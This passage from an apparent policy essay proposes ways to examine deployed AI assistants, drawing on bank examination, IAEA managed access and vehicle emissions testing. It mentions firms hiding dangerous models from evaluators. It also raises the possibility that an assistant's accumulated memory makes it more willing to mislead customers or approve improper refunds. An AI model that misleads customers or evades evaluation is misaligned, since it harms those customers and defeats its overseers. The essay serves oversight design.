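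The law balances this access with duties of confidentiality. The Right to Financial Privacy Act lets supervisors see customers' records for supervision but limits when they can pass those records to other agencies, with exceptions for some criminal investigations. An examiner who reveals a borrower's name without permission can go to prison for up to a year. An AI law could similarly protect the memories that assistants store about users, although its exceptions for criminal investigations should probably be narrower, because people tell assistants things they would not put in a loan application.

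Banking law also addresses split custody. If a bank hires another company for work such as bookkeeping or data processing, the Bank Service Company Act lets supervisors examine that work as if the bank were doing it on its own premises. A comparable rule for AI would let an evaluator examine the drug-discovery firm's assistant at the firm, the cloud host and the memory company under one legal authority.

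NTIA cited a comment from the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, that offered bank supervision as a model for AI evaluators, pointing to the New York Federal Reserve's practice of placing a team in every major bank in the city. Anthropic has also compared its embedded evaluators with bank examiners. But a bank needs a licence and can't make its examiners leave, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it.

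Bank supervision has also gone wrong in ways more access wouldn't have fixed. A 2009 review for the New York Federal Reserve, led by finance professor David Beim, found its supervisors too deferential to the banks they oversaw. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that supervisors had seen many of the problems but hadn't acted forcefully enough.

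Evaluators who spend months in a developer's offices could also become too sympathetic to it. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods before people move between auditors and AI companies, and standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies. These measures would help keep auditors independent, but a regulator also has to be willing to act on what they find.

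### Inspecting a site without learning its secrets

Nuclear inspectors have to check sites whose owners have good reasons to hide parts of them. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was checking the country's declared nuclear material. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit more places, often with 24 hours' notice.

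The Protocol allows "managed access", which means a state can cover equipment or restrict what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. These restrictions must not stop inspectors from getting credible assurance that the site has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. Inspectors can also wipe surfaces with a cloth and analyse the particles, which can show how far someone has enriched uranium without revealing the design of the machines. The Chemical Weapons Convention has similar rules for private chemical plants.

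Asking an AI assistant a short set of questions and releasing only the total score would work somewhat like the cloth. The firm could keep its notes hidden, but it would have to find a way to do so that still let the evaluator measure the danger. That is a better rule than giving the firm an unlimited right to refuse the test by citing confidentiality.

Iraq's secret nuclear programme shows the risk of relying on declarations. A firm that must list its assistants for testing could leave out a dangerous one. Inspectors can detect undeclared nuclear work from uranium particles, but a privately fine-tuned model may leave no trace outside the machine that runs it. Nuclear inspections also depend on states' consent, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021.

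### What an AI regulator could borrow

The table compares the arrangements on the points that matter most for an adapted instance.

| Arrangement | What it examines | Who holds it | Power behind it | Who runs the test | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU vehicle checks | New and registered cars | Makers and drivers | Makers must supply cars; drivers can refuse the Commission | Authorities or their laboratories | Approval tests had missed Volkswagen's software |
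| US in-use tests | Customers' cars | Drivers | Makers must test; drivers can refuse | Makers | Laboratory cycles didn't expose the software |
| Digital Services Act | Platform data and algorithms | Platforms | Binding orders and fines | Researchers or the Commission | Slow start and continuing barriers for researchers |
| Sentinel | Patients' records | Insurers and health systems | Contracts | Data holders, using a supplied program | A poorly adjusted early comparison |
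| Bank examination | A bank's affairs, including customers' files | Banks and their suppliers | Statute and licensing | Resident or visiting examiners | Supervisors didn't act forcefully on known problems |
| Nuclear managed access | Declared and suspected sites | States and operators | Treaty | International inspectors | Iraq's hidden programme and Iran's withdrawal |

An AI regulator could copy several of these methods with little change. It could test instances after months of real use, send an approved test to the firm instead of collecting its notes, and make leaks by examiners a crime. The pressure that makes companies cooperate would be harder to copy. A carmaker that refuses risks losing the approval it needs to sell its cars, and a bank risks losing its licence, but a company doesn't need a licence to give chemists an AI assistant.

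A government could create similar pressure without licensing every assistant. Firms that work with controlled drugs or dangerous toxins often already need permits, and regulators could require regular tests of a firm's assistant before renewing its permit. This requirement would not cover firms whose dangerous knowledge exists only in their data, since they might not handle any material that requires a permit.

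Regulators would also have to decide what counts as failure. A diesel car fails when its emissions exceed a legal limit, but no law limits how many dangerous questions an assistant may answer. Without such a limit, a regulator could measure the effect of the drug-discovery firm's notes but would struggle to justify an order to remove them.

A bank may be the easiest place for a government to try compulsory testing of a real adapted instance. Supervisors can already examine the bank and many of its suppliers, and they have duties of confidentiality. They could test a customer-service assistant with and without its accumulated memory, using questions that resemble ordinary customers' requests. The tests could show whether months of real use had made the assistant more willing to mislead customers or approve improper refunds, though they wouldn't assess chemical weapons risks.
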